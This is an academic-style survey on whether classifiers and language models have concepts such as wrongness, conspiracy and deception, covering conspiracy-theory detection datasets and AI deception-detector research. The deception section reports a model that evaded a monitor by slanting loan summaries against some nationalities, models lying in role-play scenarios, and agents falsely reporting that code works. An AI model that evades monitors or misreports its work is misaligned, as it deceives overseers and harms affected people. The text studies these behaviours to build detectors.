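Suppose a shop uses a language model to order stock. For each order, the model generates ten plans, marks each "wrong" or "not wrong", and carries out the cheapest plan not marked "wrong". It never misleads a supplier, because it marks every plan that would do so "wrong". For an externalist, this filter makes no difference to whether the model has the concept of wrongness, since having the concept doesn't require motivation. An internalist who takes the connection between judgment and motivation to be causal may say that the filter supplies the motivation the classifier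 lacked, if discarding a plan counts as being motivated to avoid it. Sayre-McCord would also ask whether the verdicts respond to what is actually wrong or only to what the shop's owner disapproves of.

Wedgwood's account is more demanding. It requires the agent to be disposed to follow the rule without relying on an independent justification for it. The agent meets that requirement rather too easily, because it has no justification for anything it does with its verdicts. The account also requires that the agent would be irrational if it accepted that it ought not to carry out a plan and carried it out anyway. But if a programmer deleted the filter, the agent would keep marking plans "wrong" and start choosing them, which looks more like the result of a missing part than like irrationality.

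The filter would work the same way with any other label. The programmer could set it to discard plans marked "longer than twenty words", and the agent would avoid long plans as reliably as it avoids wrong ones. Its avoidance of wrong plans is therefore a brute disposition, like Bob's avoidance of purple things.

A different agent might be a stronger candidate for having the concept of wrongness. When it marked a plan "wrong" because it would mislead a supplier, it would look for an honest way to get the stock, even at a higher price. If it later found that an earlier order had misled someone, it would try to correct this without being told to. If it learned that the supplier had known the facts all along, its verdict, explanation and plan would change together. It would sometimes question whether a kind of act it had always avoided was really wrong. Nobody could replace "wrong" with "longer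 than twenty words" in such an agent and leave everything else as it was. An internalist would have far less reason to deny that it had the concept, though some would still ask whether it cared about anything.

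## Conspiracy, conspiracy theory and deception

A report that someone broke a promise to save a life gives an annotator most of what they need to judge the act. But an annotator can't tell whether two firms conspired from a report that they raised their prices on the same day, because that depends on what their owners agreed in private.

### The parts of a conspiracy

A typical definition of conspiracy has four parts: several agents, an agreement or shared intention, secrecy, and an aim. *What is a Conspiracy Theory?* (Napolitano and Reuter, 2021) quotes the philosopher David Coady's phrase "agents acting secretly in concert", which covers everything but the aim. Some psychologists also require the aim to be bad. *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs* (Duetz, 2022) quotes a definition by two of them that includes a hidden goal widely considered unlawful or malevolent.

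Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the definition of a conspiracy. Duetz (2023), in *What Does It Mean for a Conspiracy Theory to Be a ‘Theory’?*, notes disagreements about whether a conspiracy needs more than one conspirator, a wicked purpose, powerful people behind it, a cover-up, or any success. M R. X. Dentith thinks that even arranging a surprise party can count, though Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, acknowledge that others require something more sinister or more important. The definition affects how often theories about conspiracies are true. Conspiracies happen every day if friends who plan a party count as conspirators, but if only powerful people who secretly bring about great events count, a theory that alleges a conspiracy is unlikely to be true before we consider the evidence for it.

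In English and American criminal law, a conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to do something unlawful, usually to commit a crime. Many American statutes also require one of them to take some step towards it. Planning a surprise party doesn't qualify, because the party is lawful. The agreement need not be secret or put into words, and the plan need not succeed, so people who openly agree to rob a bank and turn back at the door may still be guilty of conspiracy.

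An agreement is more than a pair of matching expectations, because it gives each person grounds for complaint if the other backs out. Someone who merely expected the other to go along may be disappointed, but has no such grounds.

### Two firms raise their prices

Suppose two petrol stations, North and South, face each other across a road. Each buys petrol at £1.40 a litre, sells 5,000 litres a day at £1.50, and makes £500. If both charged £1.56, each would still sell 5,000 litres and would make £800. If only one of them charged £1.56, most of its customers would switch to the other. It would sell 1,000 litres and make £160, while the other station would sell 9,000 and make £900.

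In one version of the story, the owners talk on the phone on Monday night. They agree that North will raise its price to £1.56 at seven the next morning, that South will follow at ten past, and that neither will undercut the other.

In the other version, the owners have never spoken. North's owner puts the price up at seven on Tuesday, intending to bring it down again on Wednesday if South doesn't follow. South's owner sees the new sign and works out that staying at £1.50 would bring in £900 on Tuesday, but only £500 on Wednesday once North had come back down. Following North would bring in £800 each day, for a total of £1,600 instead of £1,400. South's owner changes the sign at ten past seven.

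The signs, times, sales and profits are the same in both versions, but the owners conspired only in the version with the phone call. Economists sometimes call the other version "tacit collusion", but American law does not treat it as a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot go forward if it offers only parallel conduct and a bare assertion that the companies agreed.

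Now suppose that one in ten of such pairs of price rises comes from an agreement, and that a classifier sees only the record of prices and times. Let p be the probability of this record, which is the same with or without an agreement. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agreement | record) = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9p) = 0.1

The record does not change the probability of an agreement. The classifier is therefore most accurate when it always answers "no agreement", which is right in 90 per cent of cases but identifies no conspiracies, and a million more records would not change this.

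Annotators who see only the record are no better off. They might mark "collusion" whenever two neighbouring stations raise their prices by the same amount within fifteen minutes. A classifier could match these labels perfectly on held-out cases and still be wrong about nine in ten of the pairs it flagged, because the annotators meant collusion by the word but applied it based on the price changes they could see.

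Real conspiracies usually leave some traces, such as messages, meetings or a price rise that no change in costs explains, so a classifier with more evidence could do better. But conspirators have some control over these traces, whereas cats don't change their appearance to mislead an image classifier. If North and South learn that the regulator's software checks for rises within fifteen minutes of each other, owners who talk on the phone can agree to raise their prices a day apart. Owners with no agreement have nothing to hide, so they will go on changing their signs within minutes of each other. Rises close together, which once suggested a conspiracy, would then suggest innocence.

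### Two readings of "conspiracy theory"

On the descriptive reading, a conspiracy theory is any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as an important cause. Dentith defends a definition of this kind. Under it, the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a conspiracy theory, because the hijackers secretly planned the attacks together, and so is the usual account of Julius Caesar's death.

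On the evaluative reading, a conspiracy theory is an explanation of this kind that is also epistemically bad, meaning that the evidence gives poor grounds for believing it. Räikkä (2023), in *Why a Pejorative Definition of “Conspiracy Theory” Need Not Be Unfair*, gives a version with three conditions. The explanation must refer to an actual or alleged conspiracy, conflict with the generally accepted explanation if there is one, and have too little evidence to be an interesting competitor. The theory that NASA faked the first Moon landing meets all three conditions, but the usual account of Caesar's death meets only the first.

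The descriptive reading is fairly easy to teach with labelled texts. An annotator only has to decide whether the text alleges a conspiracy, not whether one took place, and the classifier receives the same text as input. The evaluative reading also requires judging evidence, much of which may lie outside the text.

### Five studies of ordinary usage

Napolitano and Reuter ran five studies to find out what people mean by "conspiracy theory". They asked 50 people to name three conditions that something must meet to be one. Three coders independently sorted the answers, and by their counts between 66 and 74 per cent of the participants gave evaluative conditions, such as "untrue", "far-fetched" or "crazy". About a third gave strongly disparaging ones. Eleven people mentioned a cover-up, and only four mentioned a conspiracy.

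Another 101 people each read a remark in which Peter reports that Maria called a theory either a "conspiracy theory" or a "scientific theory". They rated Maria's attitude to the theory from −3 (negative) to 3 (positive). The average was −1.06 for "conspiracy theory" and 1.29 for "scientific theory". Of the 52 people who read the "conspiracy theory" version, 33 gave a negative rating and 11 a positive one.

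Napolitano and Reuter also collected 68,640 Reddit comments and looked at the adjectives directly in front of "conspiracy theory" and its variants. Of the 50 most common adjectives, 25 were negative, 17 neutral and 8 positive, and the most common was "crazy". Only 6 of the 50 most common adjectives in front of plain "theory" were negative.

These results show that people think badly of conspiracy theories, but not that this opinion is part of the phrase's meaning. Most adjectives in front of "mosquito" are probably negative too, but "mosquito" isn't an evaluative word. The other two studies are more informative because they vary the theory itself.

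In one of Napolitano and Reuter's experiments, 161 people read a conversation in which Luke says that aliens built the Coricancha temple in Peru, and Anna replies that this is a conspiracy theory. In one version, Luke adds that the Incas destroyed most of the evidence to make it look as if they had built the temple themselves. In another, he says that everyone knew at the time and that most of the evidence got lost over the years. Luke alleges no conspiracy there, yet people still found Anna's phrase fitting, with an average rating of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3. They did not find it fitting when Luke credited the temple to the Chancas, another people of the region, and said that the evidence had got lost. Ratings were higher when Luke said that the Incas had destroyed the evidence, so alleging a conspiracy made a difference. Napolitano and Reuter admit that some readers may have imagined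 a cover-up that Luke never mentions.

In the remaining study, 163 people read about burglars who stole documents from a political party in Argentina in the 1980s. In the story, some people claimed that the president had ordered the crime and tried to cover it up. Most participants who learned that the claim was false would call it a conspiracy theory, while most who learned that it was true would not. Whether most Argentinians now believed the claim mattered much less. The alleged plot is the same whether the claim is true or false, so on the descriptive reading the two groups' answers should not have differed.

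This is good evidence that the descriptive reading is not the usual one, but it is less clear which reading people use instead. Napolitano and Reuter suspect that people treated falsehood as a sign of poor evidence, but their story includes no information about the evidence. They did not test a guess that turned out to be true, which would help to separate the effect of falsehood from that of poor evidence.

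They conclude that the ordinary concept is mainly evaluative, though about a third of people seem to have a descriptive one. To avoid confusion, they suggest that researchers keep "conspiracy theory" for explanations with specific epistemic faults and say "conspiratorial explanation" when they mean any explanation that cites a conspiracy.

### Defenders of the neutral definition

Those who prefer the descriptive reading mostly do not dispute these findings about usage. Dentith had already conceded in 2014 that the neutral definition departs from ordinary usage. Dentith and Tsapos argue that anyone asking what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories cannot start by defining them as bad. Tsapos, in *What Is Interesting about Conspiracy Theories?*, adds that everyday English is a doubtful source of scientific concepts, because usage changes over time and differs between cultures.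 These are good reasons for researchers to choose a neutral definition, but annotators will probably still follow ordinary usage unless they are given that definition and keep to it.

Duetz's 2022 paper criticises a different account, which Napolitano proposed separately. On that account, a conspiracy theory is a belief in a conspiracy, held in such a way that no evidence could dislodge it, because the believer would dismiss any counter-evidence as the conspirators' work. Duetz imagines Koos, who believes that Donald Trump is fighting a secret group of powerful child abusers. Koos explains away every objection for two years and then begins to have doubts. On Napolitano's account, the belief is then no longer a conspiracy theory, and perhaps never was one, since evidence did change Koos's mind. But people would still call it a conspiracy theory whatever Koos thought. This is a strong objection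 to defining the phrase by the believer's state of mind. It does not affect the five studies, because people can have a low opinion of a theory regardless of who believes it or how.

In a later paper, Duetz traces part of the bad reputation to the word "theory", which can mean an established account, a hypothesis or a hunch. People who use "conspiracy theory" as a criticism have something like a hunch in mind, which would explain why they don't apply it to the official account of 11 September. It might also explain the Argentinian results, since participants who know that a claim is true no longer regard it as a hunch. Reuter and Baumgartner go further in *Conspiracy Theories Are Not Theories*. They classified common verbs that come directly before "conspiracy theories" in Reddit comments, and 52 per cent were verbs of spreading, such as "peddle" and "push". For "fan theories", which are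 fans' guesses about films and books, the figure was 9 per cent. People evidently talk about conspiracy theories much as they talk about rumours.

*Conceptual Engineering, Conceptual Domination, and the Case of Conspiracy Theories* (Shields 2023) gives the most political reply. It accepts the results of the studies but objects to building the criticism into the concept. Shields argues that people in authority use the label "conspiracy theory" to discredit those who challenge them, whether or not the challengers have alleged a conspiracy. Räikkä is less worried, because scientists consider many hypotheses implausible but still test a few of them properly. How serious the worry is for a classifier depends on who supplied the training labels. If they came from a government's list of harmful claims, the classifier would reproduce the government's view of which questions are reasonable and apply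 it to far more people than any official could.

Some of this dispute is only about words. In *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?*, Boudry reprints an article written with Napolitano, which points out that both sides may agree that beliefs about conspiracies need not be irrational and should be assessed on their merits. But the difference in usage matters a great deal to anyone collecting labels. Suppose a third of annotators use “conspiracy theory” descriptively and the rest use it evaluatively, and a developer takes the majority vote of three annotators chosen at random. The chance that at least two use it descriptively is 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, so the official account of 11 September would be labelled a conspiracy theory about 26 per cent of the time, even though no annotator had made a mistake.

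### A criticism of what people believe

On the evaluative reading, "conspiracy theory" is a normative term, because calling an explanation epistemically bad implies that people ought not to believe it on the evidence they have. Napolitano and Reuter classify the concept as thick, like *cruel*, because using it specifies in what way a theory is bad. It also has a practical role, in guiding belief rather than action. Boudry notes that people who believe in many conspiracies often say things like "It's not a conspiracy theory, it's the truth!" They seem to accept that applying the label would mean giving up the belief, whereas a classifier that prints the label has no belief to give up.

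The correct label can therefore change while the text stays the same. One example is the claim that President Nixon helped to cover up his campaign's part in the Watergate burglary. In June 1972, when the burglary took place, an outsider who made this claim would have had little to support it. By August 1974, there was a tape recording of Nixon discussing the cover-up. The claim was a conspiracy theory throughout on the descriptive reading, but on the evaluative reading it may have started as one and then stopped being one, a change that Räikkä allows for in principle. A classifier that receives only the wording must assign the same label at both dates.

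A classifier could also receive the date and a summary of the evidence, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough and whose word to trust. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) proposes that conspiracy theories are theories undermined by the testimony of "epistemic superiors", people who are better placed to know. That seems right for theories that the Moon landing was faked. It is harder to apply when the people best placed to know are the ones under suspicion, as Nixon's staff were.

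### Deception by one agent

Deception takes only one agent, so it requires no agreement, but it still depends on an intention that may not be visible. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider how to test a detector, such as a probe, that is supposed to reveal when a language model is deceiving someone. A test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack suitable ones. The examples have to involve strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. A researcher who labels a case this way is making a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

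Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as the camouflage of a stick insect, which cannot help looking like a stick. Conditioned deception is a response to circumstances. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to games in the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe. A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably belongs at this level too. The highest level, and the only strategic one, is complex deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing.

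Conditioned and complex deception can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model wrote summaries of loan applications, and another copy of it used the summaries to decide who got a loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or training may have left it with a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

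Such an investigation would compare how the model behaves when the facts are slightly different. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who has plainly seen through it, the whining is probably just a habit. Researchers have an advantage over anyone investigating the two petrol stations, because they can run the same model a thousand times and change one detail each time.

Role-play makes it harder to label examples of deception. Chat models usually behave as honest assistants, so researchers who want such examples often put the models into a story. In one story from a set called MASK, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and would rather hide an incident there. When the President asks whether everything is secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and included descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice. The answer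 is dishonest by MASK's standard, but a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying to anyone, and Gemini may have been doing something similar. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often answered "AI researcher", which it seldom did for prompts from real users. They admit that a model may not assess whether a story is realistic until someone asks.

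A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its part in a MASK story once they said it could stop role-playing. They suggest that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. If so, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie, because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations, would be mistaking an honest error for deception.

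A wrong answer may be a clumsy refusal. In another test, the user says that a correct answer will help to make a biological weapon and asks for a single-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan, an aim that a competent deceiver would hide.

All these cases are difficult because observers may be unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Beliefs and desires together explain actions, so an observer who knows two of the three can often work out the third. A dog that heads for the kitchen surely wants food, so it probably believes there is food there. But a model that only converses takes no actions apart from what it says, so when it contradicts itself, nothing else it does shows which statement it believes.

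Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict the system's behaviour. They accept that different attributions may predict equally well, with no further fact about which is correct. Some labels for deception may therefore be indeterminate, not just unknown. The petrol station case is different, because the owners either had their conversation on Monday night or did not, even if nobody ever finds out.

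Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. One is to label statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to know what the model believes, and it is unclear whether lines spoken in a role should count. Another way is to use the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But a model that deceives without writing down its intention would be labelled "honest", and a detector that passed a test using these labels might recognise only talk about deceiving.

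Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by fine-tuning it on invented documents that present a false claim as true, and then train it to deny that belief. This sometimes works, but to check whether it has, they must establish what the model believes, which is the problem they started with.

Studying models that act as well as talk looks more promising. If a software agent reports that a program works but quietly keeps looking for the bug, its actions are evidence that it did not believe its report. Courts use similar evidence in fraud cases, convicting people based on what they knew, did and stood to gain. Smith and colleagues warn that realistic settings also allow more rival explanations, since an agent may have learned to write convincing reports only because training rewarded them.

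A detector developed on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues do not say it would fail. But nobody could show that it works without examples of strategic deception to test it on.

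## Classifiers of conspiracy and deception under test

Researchers who build conspiracy detectors nearly always train them to find texts that promote conspiracy theories, not to find conspiracies. Their annotators have to judge what a text alleges and whether its author believes it. This is easier than finding out whether two petrol stations have a secret agreement, but people still disagree.

### Reddit posts on any topic

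Some early researchers treated every post in a conspiracy forum as conspiratorial, and others searched for words such as "qanon". Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024), in *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale*, replaced these shortcuts with a definition that does not depend on the topic. A post counts if its main claim, true or false, repeats a known conspiracy theory or suggests a secret plan, and its author shows some support for the claim.

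Five trained coders applied this definition to posts from three Reddit forums about conspiracies. On the first 50 posts their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.54. Kappa compares how often people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each mark a random third of the posts as conspiratorial will agree on about 56 per cent of them, so a kappa of 0.54 corresponds to agreement on about 80 per cent. The coders next split into two groups, and each group discussed its posts and agreed on shared labels. The kappa between the groups was 0.65 in one round and 0.74 in the next, though some of this improvement probably came from discussion correcting individual slips. Only 248 of the 750 posts in the final set were conspiratorial, so labelling every post in these forums "conspiratorial" would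 have been wrong for about two thirds of them.

Diab and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on these labels. The best, RoBERTa, found 74 per cent of the conspiratorial posts, and 70 per cent of the posts it flagged were conspiratorial. They also asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model far weaker than those of 2026, whether each post described a conspiracy theory, without giving it any labelled examples. It scored about 73 per cent on both measures.

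When GPT-3.5 was asked to justify its answers, many of its false alarms seemed to depend on names and keywords. It flagged a headline about Michael Flynn urging Donald Trump to declare martial law, and cited Flynn's former military rank. It flagged a report of a journalist's death partly because the post mentioned the website Infowars. It also treated a joke about humouring Trump's supporters as sincere, and it missed a rhetorical question about how Marxism takes over countries without people realising. RoBERTa classified all these posts correctly, but it wrongly flagged a post that insulted QAnon followers and missed an unfamiliar story about vaccines altering human genes.

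Rank, website and keyword all look like proxy features. However, several of GPT-3.5's explanations also cite a claim's lack of evidence. Lack of evidence is irrelevant under the coders' definition, which the prompt did not include, but central to the ordinary, evaluative meaning of "conspiracy theory". Some of the false positives may therefore come from applying a different concept, although a model's explanation of its answer does not necessarily describe what caused it.

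### Criticism without a conspiracy

A detector can do well on mixed posts by recognising subjects that conspiracy theorists like to discuss. *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024* (Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that makes this much harder. It uses 5,000 English and 5,000 Spanish messages from Telegram channels whose users opposed mainstream views of the COVID-19 pandemic. A message is classed as conspiratorial if it presents the pandemic or public health decisions as the work of a secret, malevolent group, and as critical if it attacks those decisions without suggesting a conspiracy.

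One critical message complains that hospital administrators are firing a woman because she is not vaccinated, and one conspiratorial message describes the world's governments as puppets. Both have people to blame, others who help them, and victims, so a classifier cannot separate them just by detecting an accusation that the authorities are doing harm. Korenčić and colleagues argue that the distinction also matters in practice, because a critic whom moderators treat as a conspiracy theorist may turn to conspiracy groups for support.

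Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues (2026) report the best results on the English messages in *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis*. They trained their system on 4,000 messages and tested it on the other 1,000, of which 345 were conspiratorial. Its F1 score for conspiratorial messages was about 0.90 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of conspiratorial messages that a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The correlation between their system's labels and the annotators' was 0.84. A system that labelled every message "critical" would be right 65.5 per cent of the time but would have a correlation of zero.

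This is strong evidence that classifiers can learn more than the topic, but weaker evidence that they learn what a conspiracy is. The system builds a graph linking the people, organisations and other things mentioned in a message, and Revilla and colleagues could remove three quarters of these items, on average, without changing the classification. A few phrases may be enough to describe a plot, or a few names may usually occur with the label.

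They also compared two versions of BERT, an older language model. The version fine-tuned for this task reached a correlation of 0.796, while the one they trained on a large collection of texts from conspiracy and mainstream websites reached 0.655. Many of the differences between conspiracy websites and newspapers probably don't help a classifier tell a conspiracy theorist from an angry nurse.

### Anger as a proxy

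Korenčić and colleagues note that conspiratorial messages contain more violent words and expressions of anger than critical ones, so a classifier could score well partly by measuring anger. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *ConspEmoLLM-v2*, tested whether earlier detectors relied on emotion. They had GPT-4o write neutral and positive versions of tweets that promoted COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and kept the versions that preserved the original content and intention. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each model recognised as promoting a conspiracy theory.

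| Model | Original tweets | Neutral versions | Positive versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConspEmoLLM, fine-tuned from a model trained on emotions | 61.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| ConspLLM, fine-tuned from a general chat model | 57.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 94.7 | 62.5 | 32.8 |
| ConspEmoLLM-v2, trained on reworded tweets as well | 88.1 | 97.6 | 96.0 |

If ConspEmoLLM had learned to recognise an accusation of secret wrongdoing, a change of tone should have made little difference. ConspLLM did almost as badly, so the emotional training of ConspEmoLLM's starting model cannot fully explain the poor results. The labelled tweets may have taught both models to rely on a hostile tone, but ChatGPT, which Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune, also did worse on the reworded tweets.

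The rewording may have changed more than the tone. One Twitter user accused the World Health Organization of preaching about a new world order through pandemic control. In the neutral version of the tweet, the organisation "has discussed establishing global guidelines through pandemic management". A human evaluator and GPT-4o both still judged this a conspiracy theory, but it is hard to find a secret plan in it. The human evaluator checked only 100 of the reworded tweets, and GPT-4o, which had written them, checked the rest. Some of the older models' apparent failures may therefore be reasonable answers.

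ConspEmoLLM-v2 seems to solve the problem, but it recognised the reworded tweets more often than the originals. If it relied only on the conspiracy theory in each tweet, it would probably have done better on the originals, where the theory is usually more explicit. All 1,409 reworded tweets in its training data had the label "conspiracy", and Liu and colleagues did not reword any harmless tweets, so the model could have learned to associate GPT-4o's style with the label. It also improved on tweets written by people, from 69.5 to 76.1 per cent correct when the choices were "unrelated", "related" and "conspiracy", so it probably learned something else as well. Testing it on harmless tweets that GPT-4o had reworded would help to show how much it depends on style.

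### When annotators disagree

These scores also make the annotators' labels look more certain than they are. For *Conspiracy Frame* (Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026), 13 master's and doctoral students attended a workshop and labelled messages from Telegram channels. The full collection had 2,077 messages, of which about a fifth were conspiratorial. In the conspiratorial messages, annotators also marked up to five elements: a plan, its secrecy, the group behind it, the victims, and a call to action.

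The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.41 for whether a message was conspiratorial. For the elements of the conspiracy, it ranged from 0.63 for the victims to 0.81 for the plan. Annotators who thought a message described a plot mostly agreed on what the plot was, but there was much less agreement on whether the message described one.

In a second session, ten students judged 250 messages from channels not used earlier, and kappa fell to 0.23. If a fifth of these messages were conspiratorial too, two students agreed on about 75 per cent of them, compared with about 67 per cent by chance. Campana Piva and colleagues suggest that the fall was partly due to the unfamiliar channels and to the session's purpose, which was to evaluate language models' answers. Whatever the cause, a classifier's accuracy on these messages would mean little unless we knew whose answers it was supposed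 to match.

They also tested the Llama 3.3 language models with different prompts. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the share of conspiratorial messages that the models found by 15 percentage points, but lowered the share of their flags that were correct by about 9 points, so the F1 score hardly changed. Diab and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked GPT-3.5 to justify its answers. Ten examples raised the first share from 76 to 86 per cent and lowered the second from 69 to 59 per cent. In both studies, the examples seem to have made the models more likely to answer "yes" but no better at distinguishing conspiratorial messages from others. Fine-tuning may have more effect than examples in a prompt.

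Experts agree more often, at least when they share a definition. For *Modeling Narrative Archetypes in Conspiratorial Narratives* (Shimgekar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two researchers with several publications on the subject used Diab and colleagues' definition to label 2,000 messages from Telegram groups in Singapore. They agreed on 85 per cent of the messages, and a third expert settled the rest. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model matched the final labels 85 per cent of the time. It would be hard to show that a more accurate model understood conspiracy theories better, because it might just have learned the third expert's preferences.

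Half of those 2,000 messages were conspiratorial. Shimgekar and colleagues then applied the model to 553,648 messages and found conspiratorial ones in everyday discussions of banking, law and other subjects. If only one in twenty messages in such discussions is conspiratorial, and the model makes errors at the same rates as in the test, about three quarters of the messages it flags will be false alarms. The finding that conspiracy theories are part of ordinary conversation may be correct, but a classifier with these error rates could produce the same pattern by mistake.

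### Roles and habits of reasoning

A system with the concept of a conspiracy should have some idea of who is supposed to have done what to whom. The PsyCoMark competition (SemEval-2026 Task 10) tested this separately from classification. Its organisers wanted entrants to go "beyond topical detection". PsyCoMark's *Task Overview* defines five kinds of phrase for a system to find: the actor, action, effect, victim and evidence. Entrants could also classify whole comments as conspiratorial or not. The texts are short statements that Reddit users wrote to accompany their posts, and PsyCoMark's *Dataset Description* says that native English speakers recruited online labelled them.

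Ordinary news can have the same roles as a conspiracy theory. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement that Germany upset other EU countries by securing a disproportionate share of vaccines. The statement has an actor, an action, victims and a report as evidence, but it is not conspiratorial. Another statement, about a prisoner's death, has the same roles but is conspiratorial, because its author insists that "they" want people to believe it was suicide.

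Marhoefer and colleagues trained one model to find the roles and another to classify the statements. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77 without any information about roles. The role-finding model reached only 0.23, which they attribute partly to strict scoring of where each phrase begins and ends. A model can therefore classify these statements fairly well without being able to pick out the parts of the alleged plot, though the classifier may have represented some of them internally. The 0.77 also leaves out the hardest cases, because the official scoring ignored the 18 per cent of statements for which the annotators answered "can't tell".

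*mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Macko, 2026) describes another entry, which adapted a method for detecting machine-written text. Macko fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-32B and placed 8th out of 52 submissions. The method has nothing to do with conspiracies, so anything the system learned about them must have come from pretraining or its training examples.

Roles might also help to distinguish conspiracies from conspiracy theories, a distinction few of these researchers try to draw. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative frameworks* (2020) compares Bridgegate, a real political conspiracy in New Jersey, with Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory from 2016. The people and events in Bridgegate all belonged to one area of life. Pizzagate believers used what they took to be hidden knowledge to connect several areas that otherwise had little to do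 with one another. The hypothesis is interesting, but one example of each kind cannot show that it holds generally. Some real conspiracies surely cross several areas too, for instance when a company bribes both politicians and journalists.

In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) collected 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles and labelled each for six traits of conspiratorial reasoning, such as assuming evil motives, treating counter-evidence as part of the plot, and seeing design in random events. Two trained annotators reached moderate agreement, 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They hardly agreed on contradictory beliefs, which were rare and hard to spot in a single article. When one of the researchers later relabelled 31 excerpts without seeing the final labels, agreement was 0.52 on a similar scale.

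The training articles covered events before 2020 and the test articles covered later ones, so models could not succeed just by recognising old theories. The best models scored about 0.43 on finding every trait and 0.61 on finding the main one. People scored 0.62 and 0.70, though these human scores may be too high because the final labels were based on the annotators' own judgements. The open model Llama 3.1 did better with written guidelines alone than with guidelines plus 20 labelled examples, whereas GPT-4o did better with the examples added.

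Bates and colleagues also asked models to rewrite 50 of the excerpts in a more journalistic style. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o recognised the main trait about equally well, but Claude declined 44 per cent of these requests and GPT-4o only 6 per cent. Externalists would expect this, because they hold that recognising a bad way of reasoning does not by itself make a system unwilling to spread it. It is also possible that neither model used its ability to recognise the traits while rewriting.

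### Probes for different kinds of deception

A model's answers are hard to label as deceptive or honest, so some researchers label its instructions instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied probes trained on such labels, mostly using Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

To train the standard probe, researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in some examples and a deceptive person in others. In both cases they supply the same statement as the model's answer, such as a sentence about the size of the blue whale. The probe learns to tell from the model's internal activity which instruction the model received. Natarajan and colleagues left out the activity from the last few tokens of the statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. None of these examples is strictly a case of deception, because the researchers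 chose the words and nobody was there to mislead. Researchers hope that an instruction to deceive puts the model into the same state as really deceiving someone would.

They tested the probes on ten sets of answers that the model itself had written, some honest and some deceptive. They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

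The standard probe averaged 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues then changed the instructions, for example by describing a particular type of deception such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, averaged 0.721, meaning it put about three more pairs in every hundred in the right order than the standard probe did. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, or about eleven more pairs in every hundred than the standard probe.

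The larger gain is partly due to luck, because the researchers chose each matched probe by its results on the same answers they were scoring. To check how much, they repeatedly split each set in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a probe chosen at random. They also wrote new test cases for 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types but was among the top three probes for only 8. Matching clearly helps, though less reliably than the average gain suggests.

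The standard probe's worst result was on one part of the MASK stories, where its AUC of 0.374 was worse than guessing and honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. In one story, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction.

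Probes trained directly on examples from each set did much better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's activity therefore differs between honest and deceptive answers in nearly every set, but the differences may have little in common. One probe might detect concealed wrongdoing, while another detects only the kind of story in which people lie.

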